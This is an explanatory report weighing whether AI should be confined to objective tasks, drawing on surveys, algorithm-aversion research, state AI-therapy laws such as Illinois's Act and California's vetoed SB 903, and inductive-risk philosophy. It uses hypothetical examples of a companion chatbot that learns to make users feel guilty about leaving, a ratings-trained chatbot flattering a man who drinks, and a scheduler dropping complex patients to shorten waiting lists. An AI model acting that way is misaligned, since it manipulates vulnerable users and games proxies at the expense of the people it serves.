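# Should AI be limited to objective tasks and kept out of emotional ones?

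## What the split says and where the intuition comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast the weather and screen bank transactions for fraud. They also keep lonely people company and talk with them about their grief. Many people are comfortable with the forecasting but uncomfortable with the grief counselling, and they conclude that AI may do objective tasks but should stay out of emotional ones. This report calls that rule "the split". An objective task is one that people think has a right answer, which facts or figures can settle. An emotional task is one meant to read, change or respond to a person's feelings.

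Illinois has written a version of the split into law for therapy. There are two main alternatives to the split. One would keep AI out of value judgements, whether or not they involve feelings. The other would assess each use by what could go wrong and how well the system has done in tests, whatever the type of task.

### What the public accepts

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports a survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas of life. Most respondents would give it a big or small role in weather forecasts (74%), in catching financial criminals (70%) and benefit cheats (70%), in drug development (66%) and in working out who might have committed a crime (61%). But 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about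 their faith in God, and 66% wanted none in judging whether two people could fall in love. Kennedy and colleagues describe this as openness to "heavy data analysis" and reluctance about "personal matters", which is roughly the split between objective and emotional tasks.

But the uses respondents accepted include judgements about people. Identifying a suspect and flagging a benefit claim both put a particular person under suspicion, and a mistake can harm that person much more than a bad romantic match would. Respondents may have seen these uses as data analysis because the computer does them by sifting records. Many respondents also rejected AI for jobs that have little to do with feelings or comfort. In the same survey, 60% wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 47% wanted it to have none in choosing who serves on a jury, while 33% would allow it some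 role in jury selection.

In a survey question about mental health support, 46% of respondents would give AI at least a small role and 36% would give it none. This is about as direct a test of the split between objective and emotional tasks as a survey question can be, but it leaves the role open, so someone picturing an appointment reminder and someone picturing a chatbot therapist could have given the same answer. Still, if the public firmly believed in the split, fewer people would have given AI a role.

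The results are less clear-cut when surveys ask about more specific uses. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) listed 100 uses and asked 589 US adults to rate 12 each, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Participants also marked which of several qualities each use had, such as being risky or unnatural.

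| Use of AI | Mean acceptability (1–7) | Called it risky | Called it unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 | 33% | 17% |
| Emotional support during personal crises | 4.25 | 37% | 58% |
| Managing personal finances | 4.25 | 79% | 7% |
| Deciding eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 20% |
| AI psychologist as main source of mental health support | 3.14 | 81% | 42% |
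| Flying passenger planes with no pilot on board | 1.94 | 93% | 58% |
| Romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 97% |
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% |

Emotional support in a crisis scored the same as managing someone's money, and higher than ruling on benefits. The main complaint about the emotional support was that it was unnatural, while the main complaint about the money management was that it was risky. When the AI became a person's main source of mental health support, the score fell by more than a point and the share who called it risky more than doubled. Several of the lowest-scoring items specify that no human checks the AI, so people may have been partly rejecting the lack of supervision, whatever the task.

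Eriksson and colleagues could predict 91.4% of the variation in acceptability across the 100 uses from five such qualities: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. That figure probably overstates how well the qualities explain acceptability, because the same people judged both, and anyone who dislikes a use may attribute every bad quality to it. When the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the figure dropped to 46.6%. Unnaturalness is the quality closest to the worry about machines and feelings behind the split, but it is only one of the five predictors.

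### Why "subjective" tasks put people off

The finding that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective comes mainly from marketing research. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) described six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. It defined objective tasks as those that involve quantifiable and measurable facts, and subjective tasks as those that are open to interpretation and rest more on opinion or intuition. One experiment used four Facebook advertisements, offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's advertisement and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%, which *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Boston University's summary of the research, treats as no difference.

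Castelo and colleagues attribute the result to people's beliefs about machines. People accept that a machine can reason but doubt that it can feel or intuit, so they expect it to do badly at tasks where a human would rely on feeling. If this explanation is right, the intuition is a prediction about performance, and it gives no reason to bar a machine that does the job well. The Pew respondents had another worry, which could remain even if AI performed well. Half of them expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected it to make them better.

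The marketing experiments also showed how easily a new description can change whether a task seems objective. The researchers ran two more advertisements for the same dating algorithm. One simply offered the algorithm's advice. The other added that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data are the best way to choose whom to date, and people were more likely to click on it. In a further experiment, participants predicted a stock index with an algorithm's help. Those who read that prices depend on numerical indicators relied on the algorithm more than those who read that feelings and intuition drive prices. This gap disappeared among participants who had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions.

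Castelo and colleagues were advising marketers, and they recommend making a task seem more objective to win customers over. This makes the split awkward to use as a safety rule, because a company can get its matchmaking software classed as objective, and therefore permitted, by rewriting the advertisement.

People's ranking of tasks by objectivity is odd too. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reuses 26 tasks from the marketing research, adds one, and lists them by how objective they seemed in the original study. Diagnosing a disease comes third. Recommending a treatment comes ninth, one place above predicting the weather, although choosing a treatment can mean weighing months of life against side effects. Predicting whether an offender will commit another crime comes twenty-first, below playing the piano,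 although the prediction can be expressed as a probability. The original participants trusted the human more than the algorithm in 77% of the tasks, so any effect of subjectivity is in addition to a fairly general preference for people.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020) describes a related study of over 3,000 participants that found a similar divide in shopping. People trusted AI recommendations more when they cared about a product's practical qualities than when they cared about how it would feel or taste.

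It is unsettled how general this is. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants judge whether answers to objective and subjective economic questions were correct, and told them that the answers came either from human economists or from AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Antoniou's review of earlier work also lists mixed and null results, including a study that found little aversion to algorithms in finance and dating, the same fields as the Facebook advertisements. The experiment is some evidence that people don't mind machines handling matters of opinion. It provides very little evidence about matters of feeling, because judging economics answers is very different from comforting someone who has just lost a parent.

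### Three meanings of "objective"

Part of the trouble is that people use "objective" in three senses. They may mean that a task is numerical, so its output is a figure. They may mean that it is checkable, so everyone agrees what would count as a right answer and can check for it. Or they may mean that it is value-free, so informed people who agreed on all the facts would also agree on the output.

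A forecast of tomorrow's rainfall is all of these, or near enough. Other tasks come apart:

- A dating site's "87% compatible" is numerical, but nobody has agreed on what would show it to be wrong.
- Naming the bird in a photograph is checkable, and no number comes into it.
- The population of Baghdad in the year 900 is a value-free question with a true answer that nobody can now check.
- A bail risk score, a number that ranks defendants by their predicted chance of rearrest or of missing court, is numerical and partly checkable, since a court can see what happens to the people it releases. It is not value-free, because whoever picks the outcome to predict and the score at which to detain someone is also deciding how many harmless people to jail in order to prevent one crime.

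The rewritten dating advertisement made matchmaking sound numerical, but it didn't make a good match easier to check or settle what a good match is. An argument that AI is safe for objective work has to rest on checkability (someone would notice the mistakes) or freedom from values (there is nothing to disagree about). If people count a task as safe because it yields a number, and then trust it as though it were also checkable and value-free, limiting AI to objective tasks gives them little protection.

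### Emotional is not the same as value-laden

A task can be emotional without being value-laden, or value-laden without being emotional. A task is value-laden if informed people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the right output because they weigh outcomes differently. Tasks can be more or less value-laden. It is easy to confuse the two properties by treating "emotional" as the opposite of "objective" and then assuming that emotional tasks are the ones that involve value judgements.

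| | Hardly value-laden | Strongly value-laden |
|---|---|---|
| Not emotional | Weather forecast | Bail risk score |
| Emotional | Guided breathing exercise | Talk with a suicidal person |

A guided breathing exercise is meant to calm somebody down, so it is an emotional task by any reasonable definition. But there is little in it to argue over. The guide sets a slow count for breathing in and another for breathing out, and anyone who doubts that it helps can measure heart rates or ask people how they feel afterwards. The bail score is the reverse case. A defendant may have strong feelings about it, but its purpose is to inform a judge, not to soothe or understand the defendant.

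A crisis call with a suicidal person has both properties. The counsellor is trying to change how the caller feels, and may also have to choose between keeping the caller's confidence and sending an ambulance against the caller's wishes. Experienced counsellors who agree on how much danger the caller is in can still disagree about that choice.

The split and the rule against value judgements both allow the weather forecast and keep AI out of the talk with the suicidal person. So a disaster in a suicide conversation doesn't help us choose between them. Bail scores and breathing exercises are more useful, because the split permits the bail score and forbids the breathing exercise, while the rule against value judgements does the opposite. Someone who judges each use by its stakes and test results could allow or forbid any of the four.

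### Which harms count

AI can hurt people in many ways, and not all of them bear on which tasks it should be kept out of. Misalignment harm happens because a system pursues something other than what the people responsible for it, or the people it affects, want. The system doesn't need to have desires to pursue something in this sense. Training or design only has to push its output towards a measure that differs slightly from what people care about.

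A forecast that misses a storm because a weather station was down is an error. A swindler who uses a chatbot to court a widower for his savings is deliberately misusing it. Misalignment harm would occur if a company trained a companion chatbot, one that people use for friendship, romance or companionship, to keep conversations going, and it learned to make users feel guilty about logging off. It would also occur if designers rewarded a hospital scheduling system for short waiting lists and it learned to drop patients with complicated conditions, even though the scheduler's task doesn't involve anyone's feelings.

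The definition covers the people a system affects as well as the people who run it, because their wishes can conflict. The company in the example might be delighted with the long conversations even if its users are not. This also makes the border with misuse hard to draw. If the company learns what its training has done to users and changes nothing, many people would call the result exploitation.

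## The case for keeping AI to objective tasks

People who want to keep AI to objective tasks can accept that chatbots may usually respond well to a sad person. Their better arguments are that no one takes responsibility for what the chatbot says, and that bad responses can do a lot of damage before anyone finds out.

### Does comfort need someone who cares?

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. He was alarmed by how seriously people took it, and in a 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he asked which human purposes people should not hand over to a computer. A University of St Andrews lecture quotes his argument that knowing the emotional effect of touching another person's hand "involves having a hand at the very least". On this view, comforting somebody draws on knowledge that comes only from having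 a body and living among people. The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern have made a related case about health care, and the psychologist Anat Perry has made one about empathy in general. Adib-Moghaddam (2021), in *Artificial intelligence must not be allowed to replace the imperfection*, also doubts that machines will ever develop empathy, but offers little argument for this.

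Suppose a woman's father dies, and her brother drives two hours to sit with her. Much of the comfort comes from knowing that he chose to give up his evening for her. A chatbot could produce every sentence he said, but it would have given nothing up, and it would have said the same to anyone who typed the same thing. If being comforted partly means mattering to someone, a chatbot's sympathy lacks that part, however good the wording gets.

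Some people report feeling better after receiving sympathetic messages from an AI. Defenders of limiting AI to objective tasks can reply that the relief may depend on a half-belief that someone is there. That is a serious complaint about a product that encourages the belief, but a weaker one when users know well that they are typing to software. Sad songs and self-help books don't care about anyone either, and nobody wants to keep them from the bereaved. Defenders might answer that a book doesn't reply, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a friend. That distinction is fair, but the complaint is now that people are misled about whether the machine cares, and a company could fix some of that by being honest about what the product is.

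Another version of the argument is about promises. A therapist who tells a client "I'll be here on Thursday" has taken on an obligation. If she doesn't turn up, the client can be angry with her, and she can be ashamed. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but the company can withdraw the model before Thursday. Organisations do make promises through staff who come and go, and a court could hold a chatbot company to a contract. But a contract doesn't give the client what she wanted, which was for this particular person to keep a promise to her.

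None of this is specific to emotional tasks, which is a problem for the proposed split between emotional and objective ones. An algorithm that scores defendants for bail can't keep a promise either, or feel ashamed of having put a harmless man in jail. The St Andrews lecture presents Weizenbaum's worry as whether machines that lack human knowledge should have power over us. That question applies to courts and benefit offices at least as much as to comforting people. Someone who finds Weizenbaum convincing should probably want AI kept out of much more than emotional work, but has little reason to object to a guided breathing exercise, which works whether or not anyone cares about the person doing it.

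### Harm without an answer key

People in distress are easy to harm. Someone in despair can't easily check advice and may judge it mainly by whether it brings relief. *SB 903* (2026), a July analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, raised concern that people were relying too much on "AI therapists" without a clinician's oversight. It added that some cases involving companion chatbots had ended in tragedy.

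Defenders of the split can tie this to misalignment harm. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, which are a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of the thing that matters. The ratings reflect how a user feels tonight, but the thing that matters is how the user is doing in six months. A man who drinks because he can't face his debts may give top marks to a chatbot that tells him he has earned a night off. He doesn't report a mistake, because he doesn't think there was one, and the next round of training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like that. When a bank's fraud detector blocks a genuine payment, by contrast, the customer phones within the hour and the bank has a record of the error.

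This is probably the best argument for the split, because it explains why a system would drift away from what people want and why nobody would notice. It assumes that emotional work has no answer key, which is only partly true. Clinicians track symptoms with standard questionnaires, and researchers can compare treated and untreated patients weeks later. But those measures arrive late and are averages, so a trial could show that most users improved and still miss the conversation that made one user worse.

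Human therapists also work in private and without an answer key. The problem extends beyond emotional tasks, too. If a judge jails a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody will ever learn whether he would have turned up for trial. The mistake is as invisible as the bad advice given to the drinker, although the score looks far more objective. The argument is therefore against using AI where mistakes stay hidden. Emotional conversation makes up a large share of those cases, but the argument doesn't apply to some emotional tasks, such as guided breathing exercises.

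People can be in distress during objective tasks too. A woman asking a benefits website whether she will keep her flat may be as desperate as anyone talking to a therapist. Some people in distress also have nobody else to ask. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Critics of limiting AI to objective tasks infer that the alternative to a chatbot is often nothing. Defenders can reply that a person with no therapist also has nobody to notice when the chatbot gives bad advice. Both points seem right, and only evidence about what happens to these people could settle which matters more.

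### Licences and clear lines

Much of the political case for keeping AI to objective tasks is that licensing keeps human therapists honest, even if therapy has no set of right answers to check their work against. This argument came up repeatedly in the debate over SB 903, a 2026 California bill that copied much of the Illinois law. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) includes a legislative committee's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill. The analysis quotes the bill's co-sponsors, including the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, who argued that AI tools lack the training, judgement and "ethical accountability" of licensed clinicians. Therapists must by law keep confidences and report certain dangers, and a licensing board can discipline those who don't. The committee noted that chatbots have no legal obligation to follow the same rules.

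Teladoc Health, which provides remote medical care, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. It argued that because licensed clinicians are accountable, they should decide which AI tools suit their patients. Both sides had money at stake, since therapists would compete with therapy chatbots and health companies would like to use them. Still, Teladoc had a point, because requiring a licensed person to answer for the treatment doesn't settle which parts of the work that person may hand over to AI.

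The sponsors' best reply is that nobody can take responsibility for a thousand conversations they have never read. This is persuasive for live conversation, because the client sees the chatbot's reply before the therapist does. It is less persuasive for software that flags passages in a transcript for the therapist, because she can check each passage before acting on it.

The remaining argument is about enforcement. Companies change their chatbots often, and few state agencies could test every version, but an inspector can enforce a ban on a whole category by reading the advertisement. Such a ban will block some good products along with the bad, but its supporters may find that acceptable, much as a speed limit slows down careful drivers too. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, defended it in these terms. In a statement from his office, he described "a clear line" under which professionals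 could use AI as a tool but AI could not take their place. Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* that he drew the line between administrative or supporting work and practising psychotherapy.

Both versions of Padilla's line are about who does the job, and neither mentions feelings. The bill did mention feelings in a limit on using AI to detect emotions or mental states, but this was one of the parts people found hardest to interpret. A rule is harder to enforce when people can't tell whether they are complying with it. California's Medical Board told legislators that the wording was unclear and might be unnecessary. Teladoc argued that the limit clashed with an existing state law requiring companion chatbots to respond when a user seems suicidal, which they can hardly do without detecting the user's state of mind.

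### What the Illinois Act restricts

The clearest law of this kind is Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054), which took effect in August 2025. It has one rule for everyone and stricter rules for therapists.

Generally, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation, depending on the degree of harm.

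Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, insurance claims and logistical messages. They may also use it to keep records and therapy notes, find referrals, and analyse anonymised data on clients' progress if a professional reviews the results. If AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must explain its purpose in writing and get the client's consent. But therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, produce treatment plans that they haven't reviewed and approved, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states".

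The Act refers to emotion most directly in its definition of therapeutic communication, which includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. But the definition covers only interactions in "a clinical or professional setting", and the Act uses the term only in its rules about what licensed professionals may do with AI. The table applies a plain reading of the Act to some ordinary cases.

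| Use of AI | Does the Illinois Act allow it? |
|---|---|
| Reminding a therapist's clients about appointments | Yes |
| Drafting a treatment plan that the therapist reviews and approves | Yes |
| Comforting a therapist's client between sessions | No |
| Marking signs of despair in a session transcript for the therapist to check | No |
| Treating members of the public as an "AI therapist", with no licensed professional | No |
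| Comforting a grieving user of a general chatbot that nobody offers as therapy | Probably |

In Illinois, a therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. She may not use AI to detect a client's emotions in a transcript, even if she checks every passage herself, although choosing a treatment takes far more clinical judgement than noticing that a client sounds hopeless. Inside the clinic, then, Illinois has adopted a form of the split between objective and emotional tasks, and it restricts the use of AI more tightly for reading feelings than for exercising judgement.

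Outside the clinic, the law mostly prohibits unlicensed practice, so a chatbot may console people as long as nobody is offering therapy. The law therefore gives the most protection from AI emotional support to people who already have a therapist, although the arguments about vulnerability and hidden mistakes apply much more strongly to people who don't.

It is also unclear what the general rule covers. The Act counts as therapy any service meant to "improve" someone's mental health, which could include many wellness apps, but it exempts public self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, a close reading of the law, levon003, a non-lawyer who broadly likes it, has no idea where therapy ends and self-help begins, and expects that some companies could rebrand their products to fit. The dating advertisements showed the same weakness, since new wording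 made the same algorithm seem more objective.

The Act also exempts religious counselling and peer support, which can be as emotional as therapy. levon003 concludes that chatbots for spiritual support remain legal. That may be too hasty, because the Act defines religious counselling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of people who have experienced mental illness or addiction themselves, and a chatbot on its own is neither. But a pastor who used AI to help answer a widow's messages would probably be within the law, while a therapist who let AI answer them directly would risk a fine. This difference makes more sense if the aim is to control who may practise a profession than if it is to keep AI away from grieving people.

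The restriction on detecting mental states could remove a safeguard. On a literal reading, a therapist could not use a messaging service that alerts her when a client's messages sound suicidal. levon003 thinks the Act defines AI so broadly that it covers simple if-then rules, so an alert triggered by a list of phrases might be illegal too. It is also unclear how the rules apply to psychiatrists, since the definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

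### How many states ban AI therapy?

Published counts differ, partly because "ban" covers very different laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Vermont, Tennessee, Colorado and Maine. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states with laws aimed at such chatbots. Moen's list omits Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which permits and regulates mental health chatbots. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) includes Colorado, Maine and Utah but omits Rhode Island and Vermont. Moen included only laws whose official text was available, so a state missing from Moen's list may still have one.

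Moen's summaries show how much the laws differ:

| State | In force | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI that claims to be a therapist or doctor, or that is "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | No therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Vermont | Passed June 2026 | No therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it |
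| Tennessee | July 2026 | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional |

Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law almost word for word. Nevada's law focuses more on how a product is presented and what its makers built it to do. A general chatbot that people confide in seems to fall outside the phrase "specifically programmed", even if it has the same conversations as a purpose-built therapy chatbot. Nevada also forbids schools to use AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, and restricts clinicians' use of AI in direct care.

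Tennessee's law protects people from being fooled about a chatbot's qualifications. That is worth doing, but calling the law a ban is a stretch, because it doesn't keep AI out of emotional work. Moen describes it as a single sentence about advertising, and a company that changed its advertisement could apparently go on offering the same chatbot. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) covers the separate laws on companion chatbots that twelve states had passed by September 2026. Those laws mainly require safeguards, and mostly don't keep AI out of emotional work either.

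### California's veto

California nearly joined the stricter states. SB 903 passed its final votes 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026.

By then the bill was much softer than the Illinois law. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), dropped the wording about reassurance and empathy. It let AI detect emotions and suggest diagnoses if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. AI could hold therapeutic conversations without that approval if the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product for that purpose and it complied with federal health privacy law. With these changes, California's legislators moved some way from separating objective and emotional tasks towards a rule based on supervision and testing.

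Newsom still vetoed the bill because he thought it was too broad. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected to the range of restrictions, including a requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions, and invited legislators to keep working on ways to protect professional judgement. That account doesn't suggest that he wanted AI to practise therapy. He also signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently doing work that the law reserves for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement. AB 1979 covers health care generally and has no special rule for emotional tasks.

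The objection about screening is important because screening looks objective but can involve a value judgement. SB 903 would have let software give someone a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a clinician without prior approval. The software would have needed a professional's approval to use the score to decide how urgently the person needed help. Adding up the score has a right answer, but deciding that someone with a score of 14 can wait a month and someone with a score of 15 can't is a value judgement, much like choosing the bail score at which to detain someone.

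Nobody in the California debate could cite results from the Illinois law. The Medical Board asked legislators for any study of what the law had done for residents, and said it was unclear whether enough time had passed to tell.

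## The case for drawing the line at value judgements

A rule against value judgements would roughly reverse the priorities of the Illinois Act, which restricts therapists' use of AI more tightly for reading feelings than for clinical judgement. On this view, harm is concentrated where a system's output settles a disputed question of value. The main argument for it comes from the philosophy of science and predates machine learning.

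### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared two factory checks, one for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient in a drug and one for defects in a batch of belt buckles. Most people would demand much more evidence that the drug was safe, for moral reasons. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that their first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

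Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The error can be a false positive (a false alarm) or a false negative (a missed case). With the same evidence, reducing missed cases means accepting more false alarms, so somebody has to decide which error is worse.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists face this choice long before they accept or reject a theory. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. Their tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they took a majority vote.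 Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count.

Even a task as seemingly objective as looking for tumours on a slide can involve value judgements. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless may leave the public exposed to a poison, while calling them all cancerous may cost companies a lot of money for nothing. Larger studies would reduce both risks, but Douglas puts the price of a two-year study of 200 rats at about $3 million. Pathologists could not have been fully prevented from knowing which rats had received dioxin, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

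The changing counts show that experts have room to choose how they interpret the same evidence, though they don't prove that anyone's values caused the changes, since toxicologists had also revised the categories for liver growths in the 1980s. Douglas argues that when the evidence leaves a choice open, pathologists have to consider the foreseeable consequences of a mistake. She doesn't think this entitles them to see whatever suits them.

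### Where values get into a system

Machine-learning systems also draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence, so they run the same risk. Gabbrielle Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, imagines a program that tells human shapes from other shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be inconvenient but acceptable if the program switched on office lights, but it would have to be nearly perfect if the program kept a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. Justin Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies similar reasoning to software that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. He concludes that these systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because the people who build them must make trade-offs that reflect values.

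One of these trade-offs is choosing what to predict. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but nobody has a complete record of crimes, so developers often use rearrest as a proxy. Johnson points out that rearrest is an imperfect proxy because arrest records are biased against Black people. (Health systems have similarly predicted what patients will cost instead of how ill they are.) Even with perfect arrest records, someone would have to decide which offences to count. Choosing to predict rearrest for any offence means accepting that a shoplifter counts as much as someone who commits an assault.

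Developers also choose whose data the system learns from. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien. US regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many were unfit to drive the next morning. A dosing program trained on those trials would probably have repeated the mistake. The old dose looks more like an error than a value judgement, since hardly anyone who knew the facts would defend it, but it arguably rested on a value judgement about whose differences were worth checking.

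Someone has to decide which errors are worse. During training, developers use a formula called a loss function to set how heavily each kind of mistake counts. After training, they or their customers set a threshold, the predicted probability above which the system or its user acts. Engineers may choose the loss function and a manager the threshold, without either noticing that both choices involve a judgement about how bad a false alarm is.

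Finally, a defendant who can't see how a risk score works will struggle to argue that it weighs the wrong things. Biddle discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about the use of a proprietary risk score in sentencing. Defendants would have plenty to dispute, since even the common definitions of a fair score conflict with one another.

### Working out a threshold

The losses from the two errors determine where the threshold should be. Suppose a clinic's software estimates the probability, p, that a patient has a disease, and the clinic must decide whether to call the patient in for another test. Let C_FP be the loss from a false positive and C_FN the loss from a false negative, and assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

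- If the clinic calls the patient in, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- If it does nothing, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.

Calling the patient in is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the clinic should act when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

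In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), the computer scientist Charles Elkan derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. Costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, as well as money. Doubling both costs doesn't change the threshold, because only their ratio matters. The clinic therefore only has to say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case, not how bad a missed case is in absolute terms.

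The table shows what happens to a patient with a 30% chance of having the disease.

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case | Threshold | Decision at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Do nothing |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Call the patient in |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | Do nothing |

Calling in 100 patients like this one would produce 70 false alarms, and calling in none of them would miss 30 cases. If the two errors are equally bad, the 70 false alarms are worse, so the clinic should not call them in. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the 30 missed cases are as bad as 270 false alarms, so the clinic should call them all in, even though the patients and the software are the same.

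A clinic that never discusses how bad each kind of error is still makes a value judgement about them. Elkan notes that standard learning methods are designed to maximise accuracy, which amounts to using a probability threshold of 0.5. If the clinic accepted that default, it would be treating a missed disease as no worse than a wasted appointment.

The formula needs probabilities that match reality, and Elkan warns that one common type of classifier tends to give figures too close to 0 or 1. The formula also can't determine what the ratio should be. A patient who dreads hospitals and a patient whose mother died of the disease may want very different ratios without either being wrong about the facts.

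### Why disputed values are hard to build in

People make value judgements when they build and use AI. This can lead to misalignment harm because training pushes a system towards the target its developers stated, and a target is hard to state when people disagree about what they want. Developers can check a rainfall forecast against a rain gauge, but they have no similar way to check whether a court released the people who deserved a chance. They have to use something measurable, or a written compromise, and the system will follow it even where it differs from what people meant.

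Research on chatbots provides some evidence of this. AI companies write long specifications of how their models should behave, and use them in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set two worthwhile values against each other. In one, an employee who will face the board in 30 minutes wants a punchy paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The model has to choose between doing as the employee asks and protecting the company from a bad decision.

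Zhang and colleagues gave the requests to twelve models from four companies, and the models behaved substantially differently on more than 70,000 of them. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three AI models as judges. All five models fell short of the specification in 0.7% of cases where their responses had been most alike, compared with 9.7% where they had differed most. The researchers traced many of these failures to principles that contradicted each other or were open to interpretation. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they had interpreted the same principle differently.

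The study is decent evidence that conflicts between values are hard to specify. But every request in it involved such a conflict, so it can't show that value-laden tasks go wrong more often than others. A response can also fall short of a company's specification without hurting anyone.

Vague specifications also shift decisions to people and processes that nobody chose for the purpose. *Mind the Gap* (2026), drawing on earlier research, notes that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the people who rate a model's answers and the training algorithm have a lot of discretion over which answers count as better. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) found in experiments that training even positive or neutral values into language models could have the side effect of making them less safe or more humanlike in manner.

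The link between value-laden tasks and misalignment is partly true by definition, though, because if defendants and police want different things from a bail score, any target will go against somebody's wishes. The view would be more informative if value-laden systems also tended to do things that neither side wanted, which is harder to show. Even when people agree on values, they can choose a bad target, as with the hospital scheduler rewarded for short waiting lists.

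### If every task involves values

One objection is that the line excludes either everything or nothing. Weather forecasters have to decide how likely a storm must be before they issue a warning. Fraud detection, which most Americans accept, also needs a threshold, and Elkan notes that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large payment that is most likely genuine. Johnson concludes that algorithms can't be value-free even in principle. If she is right, a strict rule against value judgements would ban weather forecasts as well as bail scores.

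Tom Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, agrees with Johnson that value judgements are inevitable in practice, but thinks some of the arguments for this are too quick. He sets aside the trivial sense in which every project is value-laden because somebody's values led them to start it and its results affect things people care about. Asking what reasons designers have for a particular choice is more informative. Some reasons are about getting the right answer, such as a proof that a method will learn well under certain conditions. Others are about what matters, and to whom. Sterkenburg finds both kinds in the design of learning algorithms, so one system could still depend on contested values much more than another.

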